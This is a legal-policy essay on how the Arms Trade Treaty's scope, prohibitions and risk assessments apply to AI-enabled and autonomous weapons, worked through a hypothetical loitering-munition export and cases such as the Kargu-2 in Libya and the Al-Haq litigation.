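# Applying the Arms Trade Treaty's export risk assessments to AI-enabled weapon systems

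## The treaty's export tests and which AI-enabled weapons they cover

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) regulates international trade in conventional weapons, from pistols to warships. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 2 April 2013, and it entered into force on 24 December 2014. It does not ban any type of weapon. Each government that joins must run a licensing system for arms exports, refuse some transfers outright, and weigh the risk of unlawful use before it licenses any others.

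The treaty bound 118 states, known as States Parties, when its twelfth annual conference opened on 24 August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). China, France, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom are among them. Another 25 states had signed without ratifying, including the United States, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States notified the UN in July 2019 that it does not intend to join. A drone exported from the United States or Türkiye therefore needs no export assessment under the treaty, whoever buys it.

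No international office grants licences. The decision belongs to the exporting state, and the text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), gives its officials four questions:

1. Is the item within the treaty's scope (Articles 2 to 5)? If not, the remaining questions do not arise.
2. Does Article 6 prohibit the transfer, for instance because of a UN arms embargo? If so, the state must refuse.
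3. If Article 6 does not apply, how likely is harm? Under Article 7 the exporter assesses whether the arms would undermine peace and security. It also assesses whether they could serve serious violations of human rights law or of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. It considers measures to lower the risk, and must refuse if an "overriding" risk remains, a threshold whose meaning is disputed.
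4. Could the arms go astray? Article 11 requires the exporter to assess the risk of diversion, the passing of arms to an unauthorized user or, on wider readings, to an unauthorized use.

These articles mention neither AI nor software, and few authors have applied them to either. How they would work for an AI-enabled weapon mostly has to be inferred from their general wording.

### A hypothetical sale

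Suppose State A, a State Party, receives an application to export 200 loitering munitions to State B, which is fighting an insurgency near towns. A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that carries a warhead, waits over an area and then dives on a target. The munitions in this sale have automatic target recognition, which is software trained on example images to label objects in the camera's view with categories such as "truck" or "mortar". The contract includes five years of software updates from the maker.

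An AI-enabled weapon system is a weapon in which software built by machine learning helps to find, identify, select or attack targets, with or without a human decision at each step. An autonomous weapon system, which need not use machine learning, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out that the usual definition, which the US Department of Defense shares, covers landmines and radar-seeking missiles that armies have had for decades. In 2026, government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention agreed a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds the condition that the attack results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this definition is also too broad, since a system built only to hit equipment can kill people with falling debris.

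A plain remote-controlled drone, whose pilot finds the target on a video feed and fires, is neither AI-enabled nor autonomous. State B's munitions are AI-enabled however State B sets them up, but they are autonomous only if an operator can launch them and let the software choose the target.

That difference will matter a great deal when State A assesses risk, but it hardly affects whether the treaty covers a weapon, because Article 2 classifies weapons by type and does not mention who or what selects the target.

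### What counts as a conventional arm

Article 2(1) of the treaty covers eight categories of weapons: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons.

Articles 3 and 4 require exporters to apply the treaty's two main tests, in Articles 6 and 7, to some other goods. Article 3 covers ammunition that an Article 2(1) weapon fires, launches or delivers. Article 4 covers parts and components, but only when the shipment would enable someone to assemble such a weapon. Article 11 and the articles on transit, brokering, record keeping and annual reports cover only the arms in Article 2(1). A weapon classed as ammunition is therefore subject to the two main tests but not to most of the treaty's other requirements.

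Article 5(3) sets a minimum scope for the first seven categories. A State Party may define them as broadly as it likes, and the treaty encourages broad definitions, but they must cover at least what the descriptions in the UN Register of Conventional Arms covered when the treaty entered into force. The Register is a voluntary scheme, set up in 1991, through which governments report their arms transfers each year. Other UN instruments set the minimum for small arms and light weapons.

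On 24 December 2014, the date that fixed the treaty's minimum coverage, category IV of the Register was headed "combat aircraft" and did not mention unmanned aircraft. Holtom (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, traces how they were added. The governmental experts who periodically review the Register considered in both 2006 and 2013 that category IV already covered armed drones. In 2013 they discussed clearer wording but left the official text unchanged, recommending only that states report armed drones in line with the draft wording. The UN disarmament office then added "unmanned" subcategories to its online reporting form, and the ATT's form used them too. The experts did not add unmanned combat aircraft to the heading until 2016.

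The treaty's coverage of armed drones therefore depends on an interpretation of older wording. That interpretation is strong because two groups of experts reached it before the treaty took effect, and nothing in the old description required a pilot. Some States Parties also include uncrewed systems in their treaty reports, according to *Armed uncrewed systems*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

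### Four items to classify

An armed drone that fires missiles or drops bombs and then returns to base clearly counts as a combat aircraft or, if it has rotors, an attack helicopter, so all of the treaty's export tests apply to it.

The short-range loitering munition is much harder to classify. It has wings and attacks targets, as a combat aircraft does, but the Register describes aircraft that engage targets *by employing* missiles, bombs, guns or other weapons, and a loitering munition is itself the weapon. The missile category would fit better, except that the Register's description of missiles starts at a range of 25 kilometres. The meaning of range is also unclear for a munition that can circle for half an hour, because the distance it could fly in a straight line may be several times the distance at which its operator can still control it.

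A loitering munition might also be classed as ammunition. In 2013, the year the treaty opened for signature, Bolton and Zwijnenburg warned in *Futureproofing Is Never Complete* that manufacturers might present weapons such as the Switchblade, a miniature aircraft launched from a tube, as munitions to get the looser controls of Article 3. But Article 3 covers only munitions fired, launched or delivered by a weapon that Article 2(1) covers. The Switchblade would meet this condition if State A regards the launch tube as a light weapon, but if State A regards the tube as packaging, a short-range loitering munition could fall outside the treaty's minimum scope altogether. That would be an odd result for a guided weapon with a warhead, and a State Party acting in good faith should avoid it, but the text does not clearly rule it out.

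State A can settle the matter by taking the broad view that Article 5(3) encourages and treating the 200 munitions as Article 2(1) arms. This section assumes that it does.

Small uncrewed boats are a clearer gap in the treaty's coverage. A vessel counts as a warship in the Register if it displaces at least 500 tonnes, or if it can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025) reviewed 60 uncrewed surface and underwater systems from 17 countries. Most displaced 10 tonnes or less, and none with a published weight exceeded 500 tonnes. Almost half were armed or could be. The review found one recorded attack by such a craft in 2019 and at least 22 in 2024, so the gap concerns weapons already in use. A machine gun or missile fitted to the boat may fall under another category, but a boat packed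 with explosives has no separate weapon that could be covered this way.

The last item is targeting software sold alone, or a new version of the recognition model inside a weapon the buyer already owns. Software already installed in State B's munitions is exported with them and shares their classification, but a separate update has to qualify as a part or component under Article 4. Holtom reports that negotiators generally saw that article as a way to stop sellers from shipping weapons as kits. On that reading, an update does not qualify, because State B's munitions are already assembled. Some states, he adds, read Article 4 as covering items specially designed for military use, and legal commentators think parties have broad discretion over its meaning. A state could then argue that a seeker without its recognition model is an incomplete weapon and that the model is therefore a component.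 This argument is stronger for software supplied to finish new munitions than for a routine improvement to old ones. The negotiating history counts against this broader reading. In March 2013, Peru delivered a statement for 11 states proposing to add "technologies" to Article 4, but the final text left technology transfers out, as Bolton and Zwijnenburg note.

The table shows what turns on each choice. "No" means that the treaty's minimum imposes no duty; national law may still do so.

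| Item | Classification | Article 6 | Article 7 | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone | Combat aircraft or attack helicopter, Article 2(1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short-range loitering munition | Combat aircraft, Article 2(1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short-range loitering munition | Ammunition, Article 3 | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| Short-range loitering munition | Outside the minimum | No | No | No |
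| Small uncrewed boat | Below the warship description | No | No | No |
| Targeting software or update sold alone | Part or component, Article 4 | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| Targeting software or update sold alone | Not a part or component | No | No | No |

A state can still consider the risk of diversion under Article 7 where the entry is "not expressly". If State A feared that insurgents would capture ammunition, it could count that as a threat to peace and security. The only thing missing would be the separate duty to assess and prevent diversion.

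### Attempts to keep the scope current

Bolton and Zwijnenburg thought that amending the treaty so soon was politically infeasible and perhaps unwise. They proposed that governments and campaigners instead say publicly that the treaty covers both crewed and uncrewed arms, build on the work of the Register's experts, draw up and publish broad national control lists, watch how states apply the treaty, and form links with other control regimes and campaigns.

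The second remedy is weaker than they hoped. They took the 2013 experts' wording on drones as a new definition that should bind the treaty's parties, but Holtom's account shows that the official descriptions had not changed. Later improvements to the Register do not apply to the treaty either, because Article 5(3) refers to the Register as it stood on one day in 2014.

The Register itself changes slowly. A new group of experts reviewed it in 2025, and Britain, which had a member in the group, described the result to ATT delegates in March 2026, according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). The experts reaffirmed that states should report uncrewed systems that meet a category's definition. They made warships a priority because that category does not currently cover small uncrewed craft with advanced capabilities, but they produced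 no concrete outcome. García García and colleagues had offered them several fixes, including lower thresholds for warships and a new category for armed uncrewed vessels.

At the same March meeting, Linney (2026) warned in *ATT Scope*, a statement for the campaign coalition Control Arms, that autonomous weapons and some uncrewed systems "may remain outside the Treaty's controls", depending on how each state interprets the Treaty. This slightly overstates the problem for autonomous weapons as a class, because autonomy does not remove a weapon from Article 2(1). An autonomous combat aircraft, for example, is still a combat aircraft. The warning does hold for weapons whose size, range or form already puts them at the edge of a category, and new autonomous designs are often small and expendable.

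Governments at the meeting disagreed about how much this matters. Some raised AI and the blurring of civilian and military technology. Others cautioned against focusing too much on new technology when small arms, light weapons and their parts remained the priority for many states. That position is reasonable for a country where rifles cause most deaths from armed violence, and it makes a quick update of the treaty's scope unlikely. The Chair responded to comments on dual-use technology by reminding the meeting that the treaty applies to conventional arms.

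The August conference did not settle the question. It asked the working group to keep discussing scope and national control lists, and to consider whether an informal group would help, taking existing multilateral control lists into account. Several delegations had supported such a group, while others feared duplication and an overloaded agenda. The decision mentions neither AI nor autonomous weapons.

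### How far national control lists close the gap

Bolton and Zwijnenburg's third remedy has helped the most in practice. Every State Party must keep a national control list, the catalogue of goods that need an export licence. By Holtom's count in 2021, at least 38 parties based theirs on the EU's Common Military List or on the Munitions List of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. Both lists cover much more than the treaty requires. They include vessels specially designed for military use, with no 500-tonne threshold, and software specially designed or modified to operate listed equipment. If State A uses either list, the maker will probably need a licence to export a recognition model written for State B's munitions, even when it ships the model separately.

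The software entry would probably not cover a general-purpose vision model that State B retrains for itself, because the model was not specially designed for a weapon. Listing software creates a licensing requirement in national law but does not make it a conventional arm under the treaty. State A may assess the update under Articles 6 and 7, as Article 5(3) encourages, but if it used a lighter procedure, another party would struggle to show a breach.

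Many parties have no comprehensive national control list. Control Arms' *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026) add that this need not mean a regulatory gap, because other national laws may already apply. That is fair for rifles and cartridges, but a firearms act is very unlikely to cover a file of model weights. An exporter in such a country could send State B a new targeting model without asking permission.

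## When a transfer is prohibited outright

State A must check the sale against Article 6 before it weighs any risk. If any of the article's three prohibitions applies, State A cannot authorise the sale by adding training, assurances or a technical limit on the weapon, as it might under Article 7. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024), a non-binding account of how governments apply the two articles, states that Article 6 covers imports, transit, trans-shipment and brokering as well as exports. A State Party whose port the munitions pass through must therefore check the transfer against the same prohibitions.

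### UN arms embargoes

Article 6(1) bars any transfer that would violate binding measures of the UN Security Council, particularly arms embargoes. The best-known case involving an AI-enabled weapon comes from Libya, which has been under an embargo since 2011. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts that monitors the embargo reported that in 2020 forces allied to the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar with armed drones and loitering munitions. These included the Kargu-2, a small rotor-driven munition made by the Turkish firm STM. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon system and wrote that such weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning they could attack without a data link to their operator.

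The public evidence does not settle whether these weapons killed anyone without an operator's approval, although many news reports took this to be the first time an autonomous weapon had done so. The panel described how the weapons were set up to work, but it did not identify a particular strike that a Kargu-2 made without such approval, or anyone who died in one. STM's chief executive said later in 2021 that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

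The Security Council banned the supply to Libya of "arms and related materiel of all types", which covers a Kargu-2 whether a soldier steers it all the way to impact or it picks its own target. Whether a transfer breached the embargo depends on who supplied the weapon, who received it and whether the Council had allowed an exception. Türkiye is not a State Party to the Arms Trade Treaty, so its duty to respect the embargo came from the UN Charter alone. A State Party that sent the same munitions would also breach Article 6(1) of the Treaty.

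State A first checks whether State B, or the unit that will receive the munitions, is under Security Council sanctions. The Voluntary Guide interprets Article 6(1) as including binding sanctions on named people and entities, even where the Council never uses the word "embargo". AI changes this check only slightly, through the software. The Libyan embargo also bans technical assistance related to arms, and a similar ban on State B would very likely cover the maker's five years of updates. This would be true even if an update sent alone is not a component under Article 4, because State A would still be bound by the ban under the UN Charter.

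### Other treaties, and the comparison with mines

Under Article 6(2), a state must refuse a transfer that would violate its relevant obligations under other international agreements. This covers only agreements the state has joined, not customary law. States Parties have cited the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as examples of relevant agreements.

The Mine Ban Convention forbids its parties to transfer anti-personnel mines to anyone. To meet its definition, a munition must be designed to be placed under, on or near the ground or another surface, and to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person. An autonomous weapon that attacks when its camera detects a human shape resembles a mine in the second respect, because the victim's arrival sets it off and whoever deployed it does not know who the victim will be.

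State B's munitions do not meet the first element, since an aircraft circling over a valley can hardly be called "placed". They probably do not meet the second either, because their software looks for objects such as trucks and mortars, and the convention does not cover mines designed to be set off only by a vehicle. A version that landed beside a road, stopped its motors and waited for its camera to detect a person would look much more like a mine. The fact that it flew there would not help the maker's case, since armies have long scattered mines from aircraft. The maker could still argue that landing merely saves the battery and that the weapon was designed to attack from the air, so the design documents would be important evidence.

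The answer changes if an operator has to approve each detonation, because the operator then sets off the weapon rather than the victim. Autonomy can therefore determine whether Article 6(2) prohibits a transfer, although it is irrelevant to an embargo. All of this is an inference from the convention's wording, and its parties have not agreed on this reading.

The result would also vary between exporters. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are parties to the ATT but left the Mine Ban Convention between December 2025 and February 2026. If the landing version is a mine, that convention would require Germany, but not Poland, to refuse the sale.

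### A future treaty on autonomous weapons

Article 6(2) could bring a treaty on autonomous weapons into export licensing without an amendment to the ATT. No such treaty exists yet. The nearest thing is a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) made on 21 November 2026, at the end of their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. The CCW restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Nearly 100 countries had favoured negotiating a legally binding ban on weapons that kill without a human order to fire, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The United States was among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the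 parties settled on "elaborate".

The countries gave themselves two years to work on a text and did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the coalition Stop Killer Robots calling it "watered-down". Both descriptions are defensible, but nothing has changed for State A's licensing officers, because an agreement to work on a text contains no obligation that an export could violate.

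Article 6(2) would apply later only if the instrument were legally binding, State A joined it, and its terms ruled out the transfer. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers bans their transfer, but a treaty that regulated only how armies use autonomous weapons might leave exporters free to sell them. Thöni told AFP that the talks should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which are permissible but open to regulation. A ban on the first group could operate through Article 6(2). Rules for the second group would more likely matter under Article 7, as a standard for judging how State B intends to use what it buys.

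### What a state has to know

The third prohibition, Article 6(3), comes closest to people's usual fear about these weapons. A state must refuse a transfer if it has "knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. These war crimes are grave breaches of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, attacks directed against civilians or civilian objects, and other war crimes defined in agreements the exporter has joined.

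The treaty does not define knowledge. On the strictest reading, State A's officials must actually be aware of what would happen, for instance because they hold an intercepted order to use the munitions on a village. A court could infer that awareness without an admission. For example, it could do so if State A's embassy had sent home a dozen reports of State B bombing markets with similar weapons and the licensing office had read them, whatever the officials wrote in the file.

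Officials are wilfully blind when they suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it, perhaps by asking the maker not to send its test results. Many systems of criminal law treat this as knowledge because the officials chose not to know. Constructive knowledge goes further and holds the state to what it *should* have known, even if nobody in the ministry suspected anything.

States Parties disagree about how much knowledge Article 6(3) requires. Switzerland declared when it ratified the treaty in 2015 that a state must refuse a transfer if reliable information gives it substantial grounds to believe that the arms would be used in the listed crimes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in IHL, takes a similar view and adds that exporters must actively look for information. Most governments that answered the working group's questionnaire described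 knowledge as reliable information available to the state, and some included what the state should have been aware of. The Voluntary Guide recounts that in the discussion that followed, some states argued that only constructive knowledge fits the treaty's purpose, since certainty is so rare. Other participants replied that the treaty requires actual knowledge as a minimum.

The wording supports a strict reading of "knowledge". Article 6(3) concerns arms that *would* be used in crimes, while Article 7 concerns arms that *could* be, and a loose reading would blur that distinction. The drafting history may explain why the treaty does not elaborate on the term. The negotiations ran by consensus, and Kologlu argues in *The Arms Trade Treaty* that this practically gave every government a veto and forced the drafters to accommodate those least interested in a strong treaty.

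Even so, the Swiss formula of "substantial grounds" seems the better reading. Nobody can know a buyer's future conduct as they can know a past event, so a prohibition that required certainty would apply to almost no transfers. "Substantial grounds" is still a much higher threshold than a risk.

The dispute over what "knowledge" means in the ATT matters less for genocide. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state's duty to prevent genocide arises once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. An exporting state that has joined the Genocide Convention must meet that standard however the ATT is interpreted.

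### The Al-Haq case

In an English case of 2025, the parties disagreed about what knowledge Article 6(3) requires. In September 2024 the British government had suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because it had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with IHL there. It exempted parts for the F-35 combat aircraft that enter a shared international supply chain, unless they were identifiably bound for Israel. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption, arguing that constructive knowledge of a risk is enough under Article 6(3). The government answered that the article requires actual knowledge that the arms would be used in the crimes, and it relied on the contrast with Article 7.

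The High Court did not choose between them when it refused permission for the claim to proceed on 30 June 2025, in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025). Parliament has never made the ATT part of domestic law, and English courts do not normally interpret such treaties. Al-Haq argued that the court should be able to interpret the ATT because Britain's licensing criteria commit ministers to respect it. The judges rejected this, partly because the decision concerned defence and foreign relations, and partly because the minister had deliberately departed from those criteria when he made the exception.

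On 12 November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*. The leading judgment, Dingemans (2025), rests mainly on the finding that the minister had not applied the criteria. *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, by the Global Legal Action Network, a group of campaigning lawyers, correctly points out that the court did not find the exception compatible with IHL. But it slightly overstates the ruling when it adds that the court held that judges could not decide the matter at all, since Dingemans accepted for the sake of argument that the appeal court might have framed that issue differently.

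The case is therefore not a precedent for the strict reading of "knowledge", though it shows that one large exporter holds that reading. It also shows that a court may be unlikely to rule on the question. If State A's legal system resembles Britain's, its officials could adopt the narrowest defensible view of Article 6(3) and never have to justify it to a judge.

### Does a known error rate count as knowledge?

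Suppose State A has seen the maker's test results. They show that when the software chooses targets by itself over terrain like State B's, 2% of its attacks hit a civilian vehicle. One could then argue as follows:

1. State A knows that the munitions sometimes mistake civilians for military targets.
2. State B would use enough of them near towns, without a human check that catches the mistakes, for some civilians to be hit.
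3. Those strikes would be crimes listed in Article 6(3).
4. State A therefore knows that the munitions would be used in listed crimes, and must refuse.

An error rate gives State A only a probability, not knowledge, that a single munition will hit a civilian vehicle. Across the whole order, though, State A can be nearly sure that at least one will, even if it cannot say which. If each of 200 attacks has an independent 2% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and the expected number is four.

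That calculation assumes that the test rate holds in the field and that State B lets the software choose. State A would need evidence on both points, since an operator who checks the picture before each dive might reject most of the mistakes. The strict reading of "knowledge" also gives exporters a reason to avoid thorough tests, because testing gives them knowledge that a careless exporter lacks. The rule on wilful blindness covers an official who suspects a problem and chooses not to look into it, but not one who never thought to ask how the model performs. The ICRC's duty to seek out information would cover both officials.

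The third premise is the weak one, because four mistaken strikes are not necessarily four crimes. The listed crimes require a particular state of mind in the people who would commit them, here State B's commanders and operators, and State A's knowledge cannot substitute for it. In the international case law that the working group cites on crimes against humanity, "directed against" means that civilians are the intended primary target. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach only when done wilfully, which the ICRC's commentary extends to recklessness but not to ordinary carelessness. An operator who takes proper precautions, honestly trusts the software and mistakenly hits a farmer's truck has probably not committed a war crime.

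Because State B is fighting insurgents rather than another state, even fewer crimes could trigger the prohibition. Grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions arise only in wars between states, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes clearly disproportionate attacks a war crime only in international conflicts. That leaves mainly the crime of directing attacks against civilians, for which the requirement of intent is hardest to avoid.

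The premise can be repaired, because the ICRC holds that indiscriminate attacks can, depending on the circumstances, qualify as attacks directed against civilians. The case law also accepts that indiscriminate attacks may support an inference of direct attack. A commander who knows that the software cannot tell a farmer's truck from an insurgent's, and releases the weapon over a market road anyway, is not making an honest mistake. But State A would need substantial grounds to believe that State B's commanders would act this way, and the test results alone cannot provide them.

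Al-Haq's lawyers made a different argument, based on Article 6(2). Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to "ensure respect" for the Conventions, and the ICRC reads this as forbidding arms transfers where the facts or past patterns create an expectation of violations, including those that are not grave breaches. If an exporter's duty under Common Article 1 counts as a relevant obligation under Article 6(2), its knowledge under Article 6(3) matters much less. There is reason to doubt this reading, because the drafters are unlikely to have carefully listed crimes in Article 6(3) if Article 6(2) already covered every violation. Even under this reading, State A would have to expect violations of the law, and an error rate alone does not show that the errors will be violations.

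The argument becomes much stronger with a repeat order. Suppose State B fired the first 50 munitions in autonomous mode, several hit civilian vehicles, and its commanders saw the footage but changed nothing. If State B then applies for 100 more, its past conduct is evidence of recklessness, which the test results could not provide. Under the Swiss formula, State A should refuse. Even on the strict reading, State A's officials would find it hard to deny that they knew if they had seen the same footage.

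## Judging the risk of unlawful harm from an unpredictable or opaque weapon

If Article 6 does not prohibit the sale to State B, State A must assess it under Article 7 before granting a licence. Its officials estimate the potential for each harmful consequence, taking gender-based violence into account, and consider mitigating measures before deciding whether an overriding risk remains.

State B's past conduct is only part of the evidence. Beijer (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty: Application of the Risk-Assessment Criteria*, points out that the assessment concerns how a given type of arms could affect the situation in the buyer's country. State A therefore has to know how both the munitions and State B behave.

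### The consequences in Article 7(1)

Article 7(1)(a) requires State A to assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine it. International law does not define "peace and security". Vestner (2019), in *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, studied 58 governments' reports on how they apply the treaty and the laws and policies of 20 states, and found that approaches vary widely. Many states check whether the buyer is at war, and at least one checks whether the export would bring a new capability into a region. This second check matters for State B if none of its neighbours has munitions that can choose their own targets. State A may also count benefits, such as an earlier end to the insurgency. Mistaken strikes count against the export even when nobody has broken the law, because they can drive villagers towards the insurgents or hit a neighbouring country.

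Article 7(1)(b) then requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms could be used to "commit or facilitate" a serious violation of IHL. Most governments that answered the ATT working group's questionnaire take "serious violation" to cover war crimes. One also includes conduct that requires no intent and is not a crime, if repetition or the circumstances make it serious. On that view, Article 7 covers much more than the prohibition in Article 6(3). Some governments also apply the provision to arms that make a violation easier, even if it is committed with other weapons. For example, State B's army could use the camera on one of its munitions to find a fleeing family, whom soldiers on the ground then shoot.

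The same words apply to serious violations of human rights law, which include arbitrary killings and excessive force by police. Such violations would matter if State B used the munitions outside the fighting, for example against smugglers. Police may kill only as a last resort to protect life, and software that labels a truck cannot determine whether anyone's life is in danger.

Article 7(1)(b) also covers terrorism and organized crime offences under conventions that State A has joined. Vestner found few national criteria on either, partly because some exporters reason that sales to government forces carry little risk of these offences. State B's munitions would most likely contribute to such an offence through theft or capture, so this assessment overlaps with the assessment of diversion.

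### Misuse, carelessness and failure

A commander in State B might intend to attack civilians. State A should assess this risk mainly by looking at State B's past conduct, and good software should not reassure State A, since it would help the commander find victims. A careless commander might instead let the munitions choose targets over a busy road because watching the video takes too many staff. In that case, the relevant evidence is State B's training, its orders, and what it did after earlier mistakes. The munitions might also fail despite careful use. For example, the software might label a farmer's truck as a mortar carrier even though State B followed the manual and took every feasible precaution.

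Such a failure is probably not a "serious violation". The working group's Voluntary Guide follows the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal in requiring a breach of a rule that protects important values, with grave consequences for the victim. The farmer's death is grave enough, but IHL requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target and does not require the attacker to be right. If State B did everything feasible, it breached no rule. This holds even if intent is not required, because there still has to be a violation.

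This excuse covers only some failures. If an army cannot direct a weapon at a specific military target, using it is unlawful however careful the operators are. Careful use also includes choosing where to use a weapon, so an army that knows its software performs badly on market roads cannot blame the software for what happens there. It also cannot blame the software if it ignored earlier mistakes, as in the repeat-order example under Article 6(3).

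### Unpredictability and opacity

A weapon is unpredictable if nobody can reliably say in advance what it will do in given conditions. It is opaque if nobody can explain why it did what it did. An anti-vehicle mine is unpredictable but not opaque, because engineers can explain how its fuse works but nobody can predict whose car will set it off. A neural network that labels vehicles may be opaque and still make errors at a steady rate that tests can measure.

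State A will find it hard to estimate the risk of unlawful harm from an unpredictable weapon. If the weapon is opaque, it is also hard to know how far test results apply in other conditions. For example, if the maker cannot tell whether its software recognizes a mortar carrier by the mortar or by the desert behind it, it cannot have much confidence that the software will work in State B's green valleys. Opacity also means that, after a strike goes wrong, investigators may be unable to tell whether the software failed or its operators were careless.

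The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reply that predictability is a spectrum with no obvious threshold. They would weigh it with other factors, and might accept a highly unpredictable system that can do almost no harm. They adapt a framework from climate research that covers the hazard itself, the people and things exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and the measures that limit the damage. State A can find the size of the warhead in the maker's brochure, but it would need other sources to learn how many civilians live near the fighting and whether they are able to leave.

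Recent technical literature gives good reason to distrust a test done elsewhere. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe data drift, the loss of accuracy when the world no longer resembles the data a model learned from. A long war or a change of uniform can cause it. They also note that developers commonly split one dataset at random into training and testing parts. Both parts may then come from the same places, seasons and cameras, so a high score is weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in State B.

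The paper reports no experiments, and some of its warnings, such as the one about weapons that resist being shut down, hardly apply to software that only labels images. Its warning about drift does apply, because insurgents who learn what the software looks for will change their vehicles.

### What test reports and legal reviews can show

Suppose the maker reports that the software detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones as military. These figures and those that follow are invented. State B flies the munitions over two roads, each carrying 1,000 vehicles. The traffic includes 50 military vehicles on the supply road and 10 on the market road.

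| Road | False-flag rate | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply road | 2% | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |
| Market road | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| Market road | 7% | 9.5 | 69.3 | 88% |

The software is equally accurate in the first two rows. The result is worse on the market road because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so 2% of the civilian vehicles is more than 95% of the military ones. The same test report can therefore support different assessments for different places, and State A cannot interpret it without an estimate of the traffic where State B will fight.

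A maker could advertise "a 2% error rate" both here and in the earlier example about Article 6(3), but the two percentages measure different things. In the earlier example, 2% of attacks hit a civilian vehicle. Here, the software flags 2% of civilian vehicles, and if it attacked everything it flagged on the market road, 68% of attacks would hit a civilian vehicle.

The last row of the table shows why State A should ask how many vehicles the maker tested. If the 2% came from two mistakes among 100 civilian vehicles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The interval accounts only for chance variation under the test conditions. A useful report would break the results down by terrain, weather, altitude and type of vehicle, and would state whether the test images came from places absent from the model's training data and whether an operator was checking the flags.

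Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to review any new weapon they develop or acquire, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. If State A's own army has reviewed the munitions, the review can identify conditions for lawful use, such as open terrain or an operator's approval, but it will normally assume State A's training and orders. A review by State B would be more relevant, but State A would have to ask for it, because the Protocol does not oblige states to publish their reviews. Even a favourable review mainly shows that lawful use is possible and does not establish that State B will use the munitions lawfully.

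### Gender-based violence

Article 7(4) obliges exporters to "take into account" the risk that arms will be used to commit or facilitate serious acts of gender-based violence (GBV) or serious violence against women and children. The UN General Assembly has described the treaty as the first international agreement to address the link between arms and such violence. Beijer notes that the wording is weaker than the duty to refuse in Article 7(3). Vestner concludes that GBV can lead to a refusal only when it is also a serious violation of international humanitarian law or human rights law, though many serious acts of GBV will be.

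In August 2026 the States Parties endorsed voluntary six-step guidance on this paragraph. Control Arms had proposed it in 2025, and the working group revised it. It asks officials to:

1. identify which types of GBV and of violence against women and children are prevalent in the buyer's country;
2. determine which of these are serious;
3. determine whether the buyer is taking effective action to prevent them;
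4. assess the potential for the arms to commit or facilitate them;
5. identify measures that would significantly reduce the risk; and
6. decide whether an overriding risk remains.

The original version placed the decision on overriding risk before mitigation, which was the wrong way round under Article 7.

Suppose an update lets State B's munitions label people, and State B treats any man of fighting age near a suspected mortar as an insurgent. The software would flag a male farmer and ignore a woman standing beside him. Under the guidance, gender-based violence (GBV) includes acts committed because of a person's sex or socially constructed gender role, and the Voluntary Guide repeats an ICRC example in which military-age men are killed to stop them from fighting. State B would have a different motive, but it would still be killing the farmer because he is a man.

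State B might answer that sex is only one clue among several. State A could check this by asking the maker to run the same scenes with women in place of the men. If the labels change, sex determines who becomes a target, but not if the software flags anyone who loads a mortar. But officials could easily miss the problem at step 1, because they are likely to look for statistics on rape and domestic violence, while State B records the dead men as insurgents.

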